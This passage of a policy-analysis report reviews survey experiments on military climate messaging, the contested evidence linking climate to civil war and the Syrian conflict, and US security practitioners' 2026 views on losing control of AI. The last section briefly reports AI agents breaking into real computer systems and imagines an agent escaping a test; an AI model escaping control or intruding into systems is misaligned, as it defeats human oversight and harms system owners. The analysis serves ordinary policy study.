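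### A soldier's opinion piece

The best result for a military messenger comes from Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change?* They chose an ordinary soldier as the messenger, partly because retired generals had become known as party spokesmen and readers might suspect their motives. In May 2019 they recruited about 1,700 American adults, with quotas to match the population on age, race, education and other traits.

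Some participants read an invented opinion piece in *The Military Times* by a soldier with ten years in the Army, and others read one in *Scientific American* by a climate scientist. Each piece was about either the environmental and domestic effects of climate change or its effects on national security. A fifth group read about the history of baseball.

Among the most conservative participants, a statistical model estimated that 16 percent of the baseball group and 38 percent of those who read the soldier's security piece believed that humans cause climate change. The estimated share who considered climate change very or extremely dangerous was 19 percent in the baseball group and 31 percent in the soldier group, though this difference met only a looser standard of statistical significance (p < .10). None of the pieces changed conservatives' support for four policies, which included limits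 on power plant emissions and tougher fuel standards for cars.

A rise of 22 percentage points is large for about a minute's reading, but its cause is unclear. The comparison group read about baseball, so the rise includes any effect of reading about climate change at all. The soldier's environmental piece also seemed to increase belief in a human cause. Its estimated effect was not much smaller than that of his security piece (1.35 against 1.63 in the model's units), though it met only the looser standard. So the soldier may have mattered more than the security argument. The publication also changed with the author, and some conservatives may trust *The Military Times* more than *Scientific American*. Motta and colleagues expected smaller effects outside the survey, where people hear competing messages and may forget an article within days.

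*Do Source cues or frames matter?* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) measured the same belief and got the opposite result. Attributing a message to the US military generally made both Democrats and Republicans less convinced that humans cause climate change. Attributing it to the Environmental Protection Agency worked better, even though conservatives might be expected to distrust that regulator.

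One explanation is that readers don't see the military as expert on the cause of warming, which is a scientific question. The retired officers on the CNA board deliberately avoided it in 2007. But this doesn't explain why a lone soldier did so well on the same question. Readers may also respond differently to an individual who has changed his mind or speaks out of turn than to an institution with a budget. An experiment could test this by attributing the same text to a soldier, a general and the Pentagon.

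*The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief* (Brown, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, provides some further support for the idea that the messenger matters more than the theme. Brown gave climate skeptics messages about immigration, national security or climate science, from either an academic or a practitioner with working experience. The practitioners persuaded significantly more people, while the choice of theme made no significant difference.

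### Which security argument?

"National security" covers several arguments. The CNA report alone discussed unstable governments in Africa, flooded bases at home and dependence on imported oil, and a reader might accept one of these and reject another. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared three versions, about global instability, localized threats and energy. The version about energy dependence had the strongest and most consistent effects. It moved Republicans toward concern and action on climate change but moved Democrats the other way, so a campaign that used it on everyone could lose much of what it gained.

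Emphasizing energy dependence may work with Republicans because the problem has an obvious remedy that doesn't require anyone to accept climate science. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) summarizes an earlier experiment by Lockwood that fits this explanation. An energy security message increased support for expanding renewable energy, which would plausibly replace foreign fuel, but not for energy efficiency rules or financial help to poor countries.

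The generals' stories about instability in Nigeria and Darfur have a different problem, which is that they are about strangers far from American readers. McCright and colleagues describe an experiment by Hart and Nisbet in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policy after reading about victims who were far away and unlike them. When the victims were nearby and similar, Republicans' support did not change. A flooded base in Virginia is closer to home, but another experiment in the same review found that emphasizing local effects made climate change seem less severe.

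Singh and Swanson (2017) tested a message about global security in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*. In March 2015 they assigned 1,053 Mechanical Turk users to seven groups of about 150. One group read nothing, and the others read a paragraph about security, human rights or the environment, with or without its official source. Everyone then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10. The security paragraph mentioned food shortages, disease and refugees, and included a promise that the Defense Department would "keep pace with a changing climate."

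None of the paragraphs significantly raised the average rating, which was already 7.14 among people who had read nothing. Among Republicans, the paragraphs with a named source lowered it by about 1.5 to 2 points. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a message backfiring among skeptics, because the comparison is with similar people who saw no message. The paragraph from the National Academy of Sciences produced the largest drop, and the one from the UN refugee agency had a similar effect, so the reaction was not specific to the military. In 2015 Republicans may also have read "Department of Defense" as another name for the Obama administration.

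Singh and Swanson found no significant backfire when they asked people to rank climate policy against five other global issues, including terrorism and nuclear weapons. Republicans' rankings did not change significantly in any group. Mechanical Turk also attracts more Democrats than Republicans, so each group probably contained only a few dozen Republicans. A two-point drop in so small a group needs to be replicated before anyone bases a strategy on it.

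### When opponents reply

Outside an experiment, people who hear an admiral warn about rising seas are also likely to hear a politician dismiss the warning. McCright and colleagues tested whether favorable messages still persuade people who also hear opposing ones. In early 2014 they gave 1,591 Mechanical Turk users invented news articles that stressed the economy, national security, Christian stewardship, public health or none of these. Half of the articles ended with 142 words of standard arguments against climate science.

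The security article made readers much more convinced that cutting emissions would be good for national security, by a full point on a seven-point scale, or 0.66 points when the article included the denial text. The article had just given three arguments for this conclusion, so the result shows that readers understood and partly accepted it. But the article did not significantly change their general views on whether climate change was real, whether the science was sound, what the consequences would be or whether the country should cut emissions.

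The denial text was less than half as long as the security argument and worsened all four of these general views. In the model, it cut support for reducing emissions by about 0.64 points on a seven-point scale among people who called themselves extremely conservative, and had almost no effect among the extremely liberal. Conservatives were therefore the easiest group to move, but they moved away from the campaigners' position.

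A more warlike tone doesn't seem to persuade sceptics. *The climate battle in America* (2025) found that describing climate change in the language of war frightened people in both parties, especially Republicans, without making them angry. Yet it mainly changed Democrats' attitudes, so fear alone did not persuade Republicans.

Scientists who use military language may also lose some authority. In *War in the Abstract* (2026), 801 American adults read neutral and war-framed summaries of scientific research. They judged the war-framed research slightly less credible (a standardized effect of −0.28) and were slightly less willing to have the government fund it (−0.12). A war metaphor is different from an argument about military bases, but the result is consistent with the trouble climate scientists had with the security appeal in 2018.

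### Why the results differ

The results depend a good deal on what each study measures. A message has the most effect on the belief closest to what it asserts, such as whether climate change threatens national security. Its effect on belief in human causes is less predictable, and its effect on policy support is usually too small to detect. A voter can agree that rising seas threaten the naval base at Norfolk and still oppose a fuel standard that would make his truck more expensive.

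Motta and colleagues suggested that their articles failed to change policy views because the articles proposed no policy. That may be part of the reason, but Bolsen and colleagues' appeals explicitly called for renewable energy, and military leaders still had no effect on support for laws to promote it.

The experiments differ just as much in how they attribute the message. Readers in 2010 saw an article citing a Pentagon document, while later experiments used unnamed "military leaders," an experienced soldier or a department's name under a paragraph. Motta and colleagues argue that endorsements carry more weight when they go against what people expect of the speaker. If they are right, military climate warnings should lose some force each time the public hears one, and American officers had been issuing them for more than a decade by 2019. None of these experiments measured how surprised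 readers were, so this remains a guess.

Most of the samples were also too small to compare how conservatives responded to several versions of a message. Small experiments tend to miss modest effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Some of the disagreement in the published results may therefore be due to chance rather than to whether the messenger was a soldier or a scientist.

### Larger tests

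*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, published in January 2026, is a much bigger test of climate messages in general. A journal accepted the plan before the results existed, which prevents researchers from choosing their analysis afterwards. The researchers first repeated experiments on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points.

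These effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans. According to a summary of the megastudy, only 12 of 90 tests for a difference between the parties were significant, and four or five would be expected by chance. This weakens the case for choosing a security message for conservatives and an environmental one for liberals. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes. The one that most strengthened belief in climate change reduced donations by about 4 percentage points, so even a successful message may not lead people to make sacrifices.

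Compared with the megastudy's results, the 22-point change that Motta and colleagues found looks too large to rely on. The comparison isn't exact, because their figure applies only to the most conservative people and the megastudy's figures are averages over everyone. But a strategy that moved a hard-to-reach group by that much would be far more effective than most that researchers have tested.

Large experiments also suggest that boomerangs are less common than the early studies implied. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which skeptics were assigned to read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article. Among the 935 people in the final sample, the climate articles raised a combined index of attitudes by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, and the belief that climate change is urgent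 by 0.23. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a study of 60 countries, found that a message designed to provoke negative emotions reduced policy support more among conservatives than among liberals, but the difference was tiny (a standardized effect of 0.02).

The health message that produced the most hope in 2010 has held up fairly well. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, found five experiments that compared the effect of a health-framed climate message on policy attitudes with that of an unrelated message or none. In four of the five, support for government action or climate policies was greater after the health message. More broadly, another review, *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies*, found the evidence inconclusive on whether framing can overcome party divisions.

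### Would officials react in the same way?

None of these climate experiments tested a message on defense officials, serving officers or legislators, so they can't show whether the 2007 generals' report persuaded the Pentagon or whether a different messenger would have been more persuasive.

Some of the research covers people with military ties. In McCright and colleagues' sample, 47 percent had served in the armed forces or had an immediate family member who had. The security article had much the same effect on them as on everyone else. Motta and colleagues also surveyed American service members in January 2019. Nearly two-thirds expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, and more than three-quarters expected it to damage bases. Many service members were therefore already concerned, but the survey doesn't show why.

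Research on other subjects gives some reason to apply the public results to officials. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites an analysis by Kertzer of 162 experimental effects, each measured on both elites and the public. The direction of the effect did not differ between the two groups in over 98 percent of cases, and the size did not differ in almost 90 percent. But other researchers have found larger gaps on nuclear issues, which is a reason for caution on any subject where officials have specialist knowledge. *Out of the Loop Again* therefore repeated its own experiment with 117 British members of Parliament in October 2024. Researchers could test a climate message on legislators in a similar way.

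Officials may react to an article as the public does, but they rarely have to decide anything on the basis of one. A staff officer reads a briefing because it is his job, can question the person who wrote it, and then has to fit the recommendation into a plan his superiors will accept. Several of these experiments tried to persuade people that humans cause climate change, but an officer can raise a pier without believing that.

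A better test would give officers at a staff college different versions of the same briefing, some signed by a general, and ask them to divide a fixed budget for a base. Researchers could then measure whether the signature led officers to spend more on flood protection and less on other projects, such as a new hangar.

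## Did the security case go beyond the evidence or do harm?

Most of the service members Motta and colleagues surveyed expected climate change to cause military conflict. Scholars of civil war were much less sure, having spent a decade arguing over whether hot or dry years had made past wars more likely. The warnings about flooded bases don't depend on the answer, but the description of climate change as a "threat multiplier" does, and so do the generals' predictions of unrest in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

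### Hot years and African wars

In 2009 the economist Marshall Burke and four colleagues compared temperatures with civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 2002. In *Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa*, they estimated that an extra 1°C in a given year raised the chance that a country was at war by about 4.5 percentage points, from an average of 11 percent. Combining this estimate with climate models, they projected roughly 54 percent more conflict by 2030. The political scientist Halvard Buhaug replied in the same journal in 2010 with *Climate not to blame for African civil wars*. When he changed some of the data and the statistical model, the link disappeared.

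Burke's team and Buhaug disagreed first about what to count. Burke's team counted every year in which a war killed more than 1,000 people in battle, while Buhaug preferred to count the outbreak of any conflict that eventually reached that total. Suppose a rebellion kills 60 people in its first year and 3,000 in its fifth. Buhaug would look at the weather in the first year, and Burke's team would look at the weather in the fifth. Burke, Dykema and colleagues replied in *Climate and Civil War* (2010) that the year when a small war becomes a large one is particularly interesting, because a bad harvest makes joining the rebels more attractive. But they too found a weaker link with temperature when they included all wars with at least 25 battle deaths.

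The second dispute was about how to separate the effects of heat from those of other conditions in hot countries. Hot countries tend to be poorer and less democratic, so comparing Chad with Lesotho would confuse heat with poverty. Burke's team used "fixed effects," which give each country its own baseline, so that the model compares Chad in an unusually hot year with Chad in an ordinary one. Buhaug left the baselines out of his main models, and in others he controlled for the previous year's income. Burke and colleagues objected that leaving out the baselines confuses heat with poverty again, and that controlling for income can hide the effect they were looking for. If heat leads to war by ruining harvests, holding income constant removes part of that effect. Burke's team had the stronger argument. When they put Buhaug's preferred climate data into their own model, the estimated effect of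 temperature roughly doubled.

Buhaug's objection to the study period was stronger. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* (Bollfrass and Shaver, 2015) recounts his point that temperatures and conflict both rose during the two decades Burke's team studied, but after 2000 temperatures kept rising while wars became less common. Burke's team extended their data to 2008 and found no statistically significant link between temperature and conflict for 2003 to 2008. They noted that African incomes had grown six times as fast in those years as in the earlier period and that governments had become more democratic.

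Burke's team treated the later years, the smaller wars and the wars outside Africa, where they also saw little effect, as different questions from the one they had asked. Each exception is reasonable, but together they leave a finding about large wars in one region over 22 years, which is a weak basis for a projection to 2030. Buhaug, Hegre and Strand (2010) ran a wider set of tests in *Sensitivity Analysis of Climate Variability and Civil War* and still found no link. If growth and democracy did break the link in Africa, that fits the generals' account, in which climate does its damage through weak states, better than a universal rule that heat causes war.

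### Three links in the Syrian chain

Syria became the standard example after its civil war began in 2011. President Obama said in 2015 that drought had "helped fuel the early unrest," and the CNA board made a similar argument in its 2014 update. The most cited study was *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (2015), by Colin Kelley and colleagues, most of them earth scientists. They argued that greenhouse gases had made a drought like Syria's more than twice as likely, and that the drought had displaced as many as 1.5 million people, whose migration added to the pressures behind the uprising.

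*Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (Selby, Dahi and colleagues, 2017) checked each of these steps. The drought was real. In the winter of 2007–08, two weather stations in northeastern Syria recorded 25 and 12 percent of their normal rainfall, the lowest on record at both. But over the three drought years, Aleppo, Damascus and Homs got more rain than average. Kelley's rainfall data covered a region that included parts of 14 other countries, and his team had no separate findings for Syria.

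As in the African dispute, the choice of model mattered. Kelley's team fitted a straight line to rainfall since 1931 and found that the region was drying. Selby and colleagues found no significant trend up to 1998 and then one very dry decade. A straight line through a flat series with a dry end slopes downward, so the same numbers can look like a long-term trend or a bad decade. Because rainfall there varies so much from year to year, the lack of a clear trend is only weak evidence that warming played no part. Selby's team claimed only that nobody had shown that warming played a part.

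The migration figure, which was much easier to check, came from one Syrian official quoted in a short humanitarian news report. He may have meant the number of people the drought affected. The usual UN and Syrian government estimate was 40,000 to 60,000 families, or very roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people. Selby roughly calculated that these migrants accounted for at most 4 to 12 percent of urban growth between 2003 and 2010, whereas Kelley's team had implied about half.

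Farmers had other reasons to leave. The government removed fuel subsidies in May 2008, and the price of fuel rose 342 percent overnight. A year later it removed fertilizer subsidies, and fertilizer prices rose by 200 to 450 percent. Farmers in the worst-hit province irrigated most of their wheat, so the higher fuel and fertilizer prices may have hurt many of them more than the lack of rain did.

The last step, from migration to revolt, had the least support. Kelley's team had quoted only one displaced farmer. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan and heard in only one that migrants from the northeast had been involved in the early unrest. Local leaders in Dara'a, where mass protests took hold, gave the government 13 demands. They wanted political reform, cheaper fuel and the return of women teachers expelled for wearing the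 niqab, but they did not mention drought or migrants. Refugees in Jordan can't speak for every Syrian city, so migrants may still have played a role elsewhere.

Later reviewers still disagree about the rain but have mostly dropped the strongest claims about its role in the war. *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a Joint Research Centre brief for the European Commission by Nina von Uexkull and Buhaug, accepts the long-term drying that Selby's team rejected. But it finds "little evidence that drought and displacement were important factors" in the protests and attributes the war to the government's ruthless response. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (2024), a review by Xie, Hao and colleagues, credits Selby with helping to debunk the strongest claims but cites newer studies in which low rainfall was one cause among several, probably not a leading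 one. The review later repeats Kelley's version as an example of an economic shock.

The case for a climate cause is weaker for Darfur, the example in the 2007 generals' report. Selby and colleagues cite research showing that the war neither took place during a drought nor directly followed one, and they describe it as essentially a counterinsurgency campaign with political and economic causes.

Exaggeration also helped opponents of climate policy. *Study Challenges Warming Link to Syrian Civil War*, a post from the free-market think tank CEI, used Selby's findings to dispute Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that Kelley's study showed climate change was "directly related to the growth of terrorism." The post also quotes Kelley's team warning that civil unrest never has "a simple or unique cause." Sanders had left out this caveat, which would have protected him from most of the criticism.

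### What the rivals could agree on

Burke and Buhaug later both took part in an attempt to settle the question. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues approached 12 experts from several disciplines who had reached different conclusions, and 11 agreed to take part. Each expert gave an interview of six to eight hours, which included explaining how they might be wrong. The group then met for two days, after which its members could revise their estimates.

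The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the last century. Every expert's range of plausible values included 10 percent. They ranked four of 16 causes of conflict as especially influential: low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They ranked climate low on the list and considered its influence the most uncertain of the 16.

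Mach and colleagues also asked how often climate had substantially raised the risk, or would do so if today's societies lived in a warmer world, with warming measured from preindustrial levels.

| Situation | Average estimate of a substantial increase in conflict risk |
|---|---|
| Conflicts to date | 5% of conflicts |
| About 2°C of warming | 13% probability |
| About 4°C of warming | 26% probability |

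The experts' individual answers ranged from 0 to 15 percent for past conflicts and from 10 to 50 percent for 4°C of warming. These are careful judgments rather than measurements, but they show that people who had publicly accused each other of bad statistics could agree that the effect was real and small.

In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme, one of Selby's co-authors, complained that the study blurs "climate" with climate change. This is a serious problem for the headline figure of 3 to 20 percent, because it includes the effects of ordinary droughts and natural cycles such as El Niño, which would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions. The share due to warming must be smaller, unless warming also prevented some conflicts, and the experts did not estimate it separately.

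Newer reviews are more precise about where climate matters. Von Uexkull and Buhaug have medium confidence that it affects how violence develops more than whether it breaks out, and that it matters more for local clashes than for major civil wars. They have high confidence that poverty, bad government and similar conditions have had larger direct effects than climate. They also find limited evidence that people displaced by climate cause conflict where they arrive, except in herding regions such as the Sahel. Migration was central to General Wald's account of Nigeria and Kelley's account of Syria, but it is one of the least supported links between climate and conflict.

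### How big is the multiplier?

*Does climate change cause conflict*, a post from the International Growth Centre, reports one estimate of the multiplier's size. A 2024 analysis by Burke and others pooled many earlier studies and found that a moderate worsening of the climate, such as hotter or drier conditions, increased violence between groups by about 2.5 percent on average. In a district with 200 violent clashes a year, that would mean 205. Many regions may see two to four times that much warming in coming decades, which would mean 210 to 220 clashes if the effect grows in proportion.

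The risk of conflict may not rise in proportion to the severity of drought. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* describes a study of conflicts between 1950 and 2023 in which the risk rose during El Niño periods, but only after drought passed certain thresholds. If so, an average of 2.5 percent would overstate the effect of mild droughts and understate that of the worst ones. The result also changed with the size of the areas the researchers compared, so planners can't yet use the thresholds.

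On this evidence, "threat multiplier" is a fair description if it means that drought and heat make violence somewhat worse in places that are already poor, badly governed and violent. The evidence doesn't support "catalyst," the word the CNA board used in 2014, if that means that climate starts wars. The board adopted this stronger word while at least some researchers were moving away from treating climate as a direct cause. *The nexus of climate and conflict in the Lake Chad Region*, a 2025 review, found that studies before 2012 leaned toward that view and that later ones treated climate as one of many causes.

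A harder objection, from Selby and colleagues, is that nobody can refute the weakest form of the claim. They noted that Kelley's team variously described drought as a possible "primary factor" in the war, a "substantial factor," and something that may have "contributed." If a critic disproves the first, a defender can still fall back on the last, because no one can show that drought made no difference at all. "Threat multiplier" is hard to refute for a similar reason, since a defender can count a war after a drought as confirmation and explain peace by saying there was no threat to multiply.

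The claim that climate change is a "threat multiplier" can be tested if the people making it say beforehand what they expect to happen. If it is true, the same drought should lead to more violence where farmers depend on rain and the government excludes some ethnic groups than where neither is true. Researchers have tested this, and von Uexkull and Buhaug report medium confidence in the result. The generals never said how large the effect would be, so much of what happened afterwards could have been counted as evidence for their claim. Intelligence analysts were more careful. In 2008 they judged that climate change alone was unlikely to make any state fail by 2030, and nothing in the later research contradicts that judgment.

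### Are soldiers the wrong people for the job?

Calling a problem a security threat can be a bad way to present it even if the claim is accurate. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued this in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990), responding to proposals like Ullman's and Mathews's to redefine security. He thought that foreign attack and environmental damage had little in common. An attacker means to do harm, whereas pollution is usually a by-product of ordinary life, often caused by one's fellow citizens. Military institutions are secretive and organized around rivalry with other countries, but environmental problems require openness and cooperation with them. Deudney feared that campaigners who appealed to nationalist emotion would strengthen the attitudes that made cooperation difficult, a worry that also applies to an AI arms race.

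The usual reply is that people in the armed forces don't all think the same way. The forces employ engineers and oceanographers as well as fighter pilots, and the US Navy helped pay for the measurements that showed carbon dioxide rising. Corry's idea of riskification broadens this reply, because treating something as a risk doesn't require an enemy. Goodman's office worked with Russia on waste from Russian submarines.

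The reply is convincing about military bases but much less so about the causes of warming, since the Pentagon mainly sought exemptions in the Kyoto negotiations. Secrecy was also a problem, because the 2008 intelligence assessment stayed classified although both parties in Congress wanted it released. Mach's experts thought that measures such as crop insurance, cash transfers and better land rights might reduce climate-related conflict, but military leaders can only recommend these measures and others have to provide them.

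### Who becomes the danger?

Betsy Hartmann, a scholar of development and population policy, argued in *Rethinking climate refugees and climate conflict* (2010) that stories like the generals' revive an old colonial picture of poor farmers who ruin their land, move and then fight. The picture leaves out the governments and economic policies that made the farmers poor, and it presents people who need help as a threat. She also warned that such stories would give armed forces a larger role in development aid.

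She could point, for example, to Schwartz and Randall's 2003 scenario, in which the United States strengthens its borders against starving people from the Caribbean and Latin America. Selby and colleagues note that during Europe's refugee crisis in 2015, some commentators called Syrians "climate refugees" and predicted that their numbers would grow as the planet warmed. That label also suits the government the refugees were fleeing. Syria's agriculture minister had said that the drought was "beyond our capacity as a country to deal with," which leaves out the subsidies his government had just removed.

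Justin Mankin, a climate scientist who co-wrote the El Niño study, has made a similar criticism. He told Inside Climate News that blaming conflict mainly on climate draws attention away from corruption and failed institutions, and that a broad security framing "invites militarized responses" to problems of development and government. He had just helped to show that climate extremes raise the risk of war, so he was not denying the link.

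Defenders of the security case can answer that the 2007 board wanted regional commanders to help poor countries prepare, and that its members asked for more attention to Africa. They can also point out that hostility to migrants doesn't depend on climate arguments. The second Trump administration made border control a priority while dismissing climate change.

But the help was the weakest part of what followed. Most of the changes to building standards and base plans survived, while Hegseth cut research into climate and unrest in Africa. The generals had pointed to Nigerians and Sudanese to explain why the subject mattered, but the lasting benefits went mainly to bases in places like Florida and Virginia. Even so, no army used the argument to take over aid to poor countries, which was the more sinister outcome Hartmann feared.

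### Seawalls instead of emission cuts

Critics also charge that the security framing shifts effort from preventing climate change to defending against it. Armed forces are good at protecting things, and a country that feels protected may lose interest in cutting emissions. Such defense has limits. Mach's experts put the chance that investment could reduce climate-related conflict risk at 67 percent for conflicts to date and 57 percent in a world 4°C warmer. Von Uexkull and Buhaug call cutting emissions the only sustainable way to minimize the risk in the long term.

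The outcome looks much as the critics predicted, because efforts to protect bases outlasted most of the military's emission targets, but it is harder to show that the security framing caused this. The Pentagon had resisted limits on its fuel ten years before the generals' report, and the generals recommended targets for cutting emissions. Adaptation also brings local benefits that emission cuts lack, under any framing. The charge requires that money or votes moved from emission cuts to defense. The spending figures don't show such a shift, because the Pentagon's climate requests put efficient engines and backup power under the same label.

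The framing may have done subtler damage by letting politicians acknowledge the problem without acting on it. A legislator could vote to call climate change a direct threat to national security, as dozens of House Republicans did in 2017, without voting to cut emissions. It is doubtful that any of them would otherwise have supported emission cuts, since conservatives' policy views changed little in the survey experiments.

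### Did anyone use emergency powers?

Defenders make a more general reply to all these critics: treating climate change as a security threat led mostly to planning and precaution, not the emergency politics that securitization theory warns about. The American record largely supports them, because Congress acted through ordinary defense bills and House Democrats could order the Pentagon to redo a weak report.

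The closest thing to an exception was President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, in June 2022 to increase production of heat pumps, insulation and solar panel parts. Congress has repeatedly renewed the law, and a president can use it without declaring an emergency, so it hardly counts as exceptional by Floyd's test. Biden also used it for prevention, which is evidence against critics who expected security powers to serve only defense.

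The precautions were real but limited. Few American bases had met their legal duty to plan for resilience by 2025, so a critic could fairly say that the security framing produced more talk than protection. The absence of emergency measures also does not show that the critics were wrong about emergency politics in general. On January 20, 2025, the day he revoked Biden's climate order, President Trump cited national security in declaring a national energy emergency, which he used to speed up oil, gas and coal projects while leaving out wind and solar.

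## How do security institutions regard AI loss of control today?

Many American security practitioners think people could well lose control of AI within ten years, but in its published strategy the Pentagon treats slow adoption as the greater danger. This was still the case in December 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems that summer. The best evidence of practitioners' views is the IST survey, released in September 2026, though its strength depends on who responded and how they understood the questions.

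### What 111 practitioners expected

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 87 percent of them had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, nearly half had served in the Defense Department and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies. The sample included former under secretaries and retired generals. Respondents answered more than 70 questions in confidence, and IST offered each of them $150.

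The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them put it at 10 percent or more. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters toward both ends, so few respondents held the median view. They also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI system that matched humans in every field.

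When respondents ranked threats to national security, they most often chose misuse of AI by human adversaries, such as for help with biological or cyber weapons, which 72 percent put in their top three. Automated disinformation followed at 51 percent. "Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems," one form of loss of control, tied for third at 39 percent.

These answers are compatible, since an official can expect an accident and still worry more about China. The wording of the options may also have mattered. In a separate question about military uses of AI, the most common worry, which 62 percent put in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control. It ranked above the worry that adversaries' AI would erode American superiority. This too is a way of losing control to AI, because a commander who can't keep up with a system has little choice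 but to approve what it recommends. The two questions offered different alternatives, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What did they mean by losing control?

The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, but most put it below 5 percent. Someone who gave typical answers to both questions would see about a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, and less than a 5 percent chance of AI killing more than 10 million people by any route before 2050. Those answers imply that at most about 15 percent of losses of control (5 ÷ 33) would lead to a catastrophe on that scale.

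Most respondents were therefore probably imagining something much milder than human extinction. According to the survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the question concerned AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it." If respondents took this literally, many expect a permanent loss of control that kills relatively few people, such as an irreversible handover of decisions. But if they read it loosely, they might have counted an agent that escaped from a test for a weekend. The 33 percent can't be used as an estimate of either until a new survey asks about the two separately.

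IST's publicity made the results sound firmer than they were. IST announced in its release that 33 percent of respondents "expected" the scenario, but 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave it, not the share who expected it. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But at least half of them put the chance at one in three or lower, and the published quartiles imply that between a quarter and a half thought it more likely than not.

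The release also led with the claim that a majority of experts see the risk of an AI catastrophe as at or above the level they would accept. That majority is 61 percent of only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both relevant questions. It consists of 34 people, or 31 percent of the whole sample, and nine of them put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it. Of those asked for a limit, 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name one.

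### Who answered and who paid

IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and then through referrals from those respondents. As a result, 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. The sample includes few people who have thought little about AI but would have to carry out a new policy, such as logistics officers or budget examiners. People who consider loss of control silly also had less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the survey.

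Even if all 239 people who did not complete the survey would have put the chance of losing control below 10 percent, more than a quarter of the 350 invited would still have put it at 10 percent or more. So despite the low response rate, the view is not a fringe one among the people IST knew how to reach, but the survey can't show how common it is in the Pentagon.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the project. FLI is a nonprofit that published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions. But FLI was also a partner in the project, and its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, used the launch to urge policymakers to discuss AI risks with China.

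A sponsor can influence a survey through the choice of questions and who is invited, without altering the data. But IST published several results that don't help FLI's campaign. Misuse outranked loss of control, and most respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent. Some said the idea of human-level AI shouldn't guide policy, and one complained that "leadership has focused too much on the risk." The Forecasting Research Institute, an outside research group, also advised on the questions, and two of its staff are among the survey's four authors. If FLI's priorities had any effect, it was probably on the questions and headlines rather than the results.

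Confidentiality probably made the answers franker, but it also means that no respondent has to defend them to a superior or a congressional committee. Institute for Security and Technology staff noted that strong support for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers had not led to broad public calls for it. That support came from the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, a subset of the respondents.

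### The "doom loop"

On September 10, eight days after the survey came out, the Pentagon's chief technology officer publicly took a very different view. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who has led the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI, told a defense industry conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about AI destroying humanity or putting 40 percent of Americans out of work. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes him as dismissing "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet."

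The tweet was by Jacob Coxon, a former engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post had more than 150 million views by the time Michael spoke.

Michael was responding to a viral post, not an intelligence assessment, much as Andrew Marshall had commented on the 2003 climate scenario only after a newspaper made it notorious. Michael treated fears of extinction, fears of unemployment and opposition to data centers as one general fear of change, so he never had to explain why a system could not escape control. He accepted that AI might do harm, but thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce it.

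Michael had been more worried about AI in June, when the danger involved human attackers. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported that he found the weaponization of AI models concerning. Respondents to the IST survey also ranked misuse first, but most of them still gave loss of control a substantial probability.

Michael's remark fits the Pentagon's written strategy, though a conference remark alone is weak evidence of an institution's policy. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Its strategists therefore knew of misalignment and chose to accept that risk for the sake of speed. They wrote this six months before the summer's incidents, and Michael spoke after those incidents.

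### Who may limit the machine?

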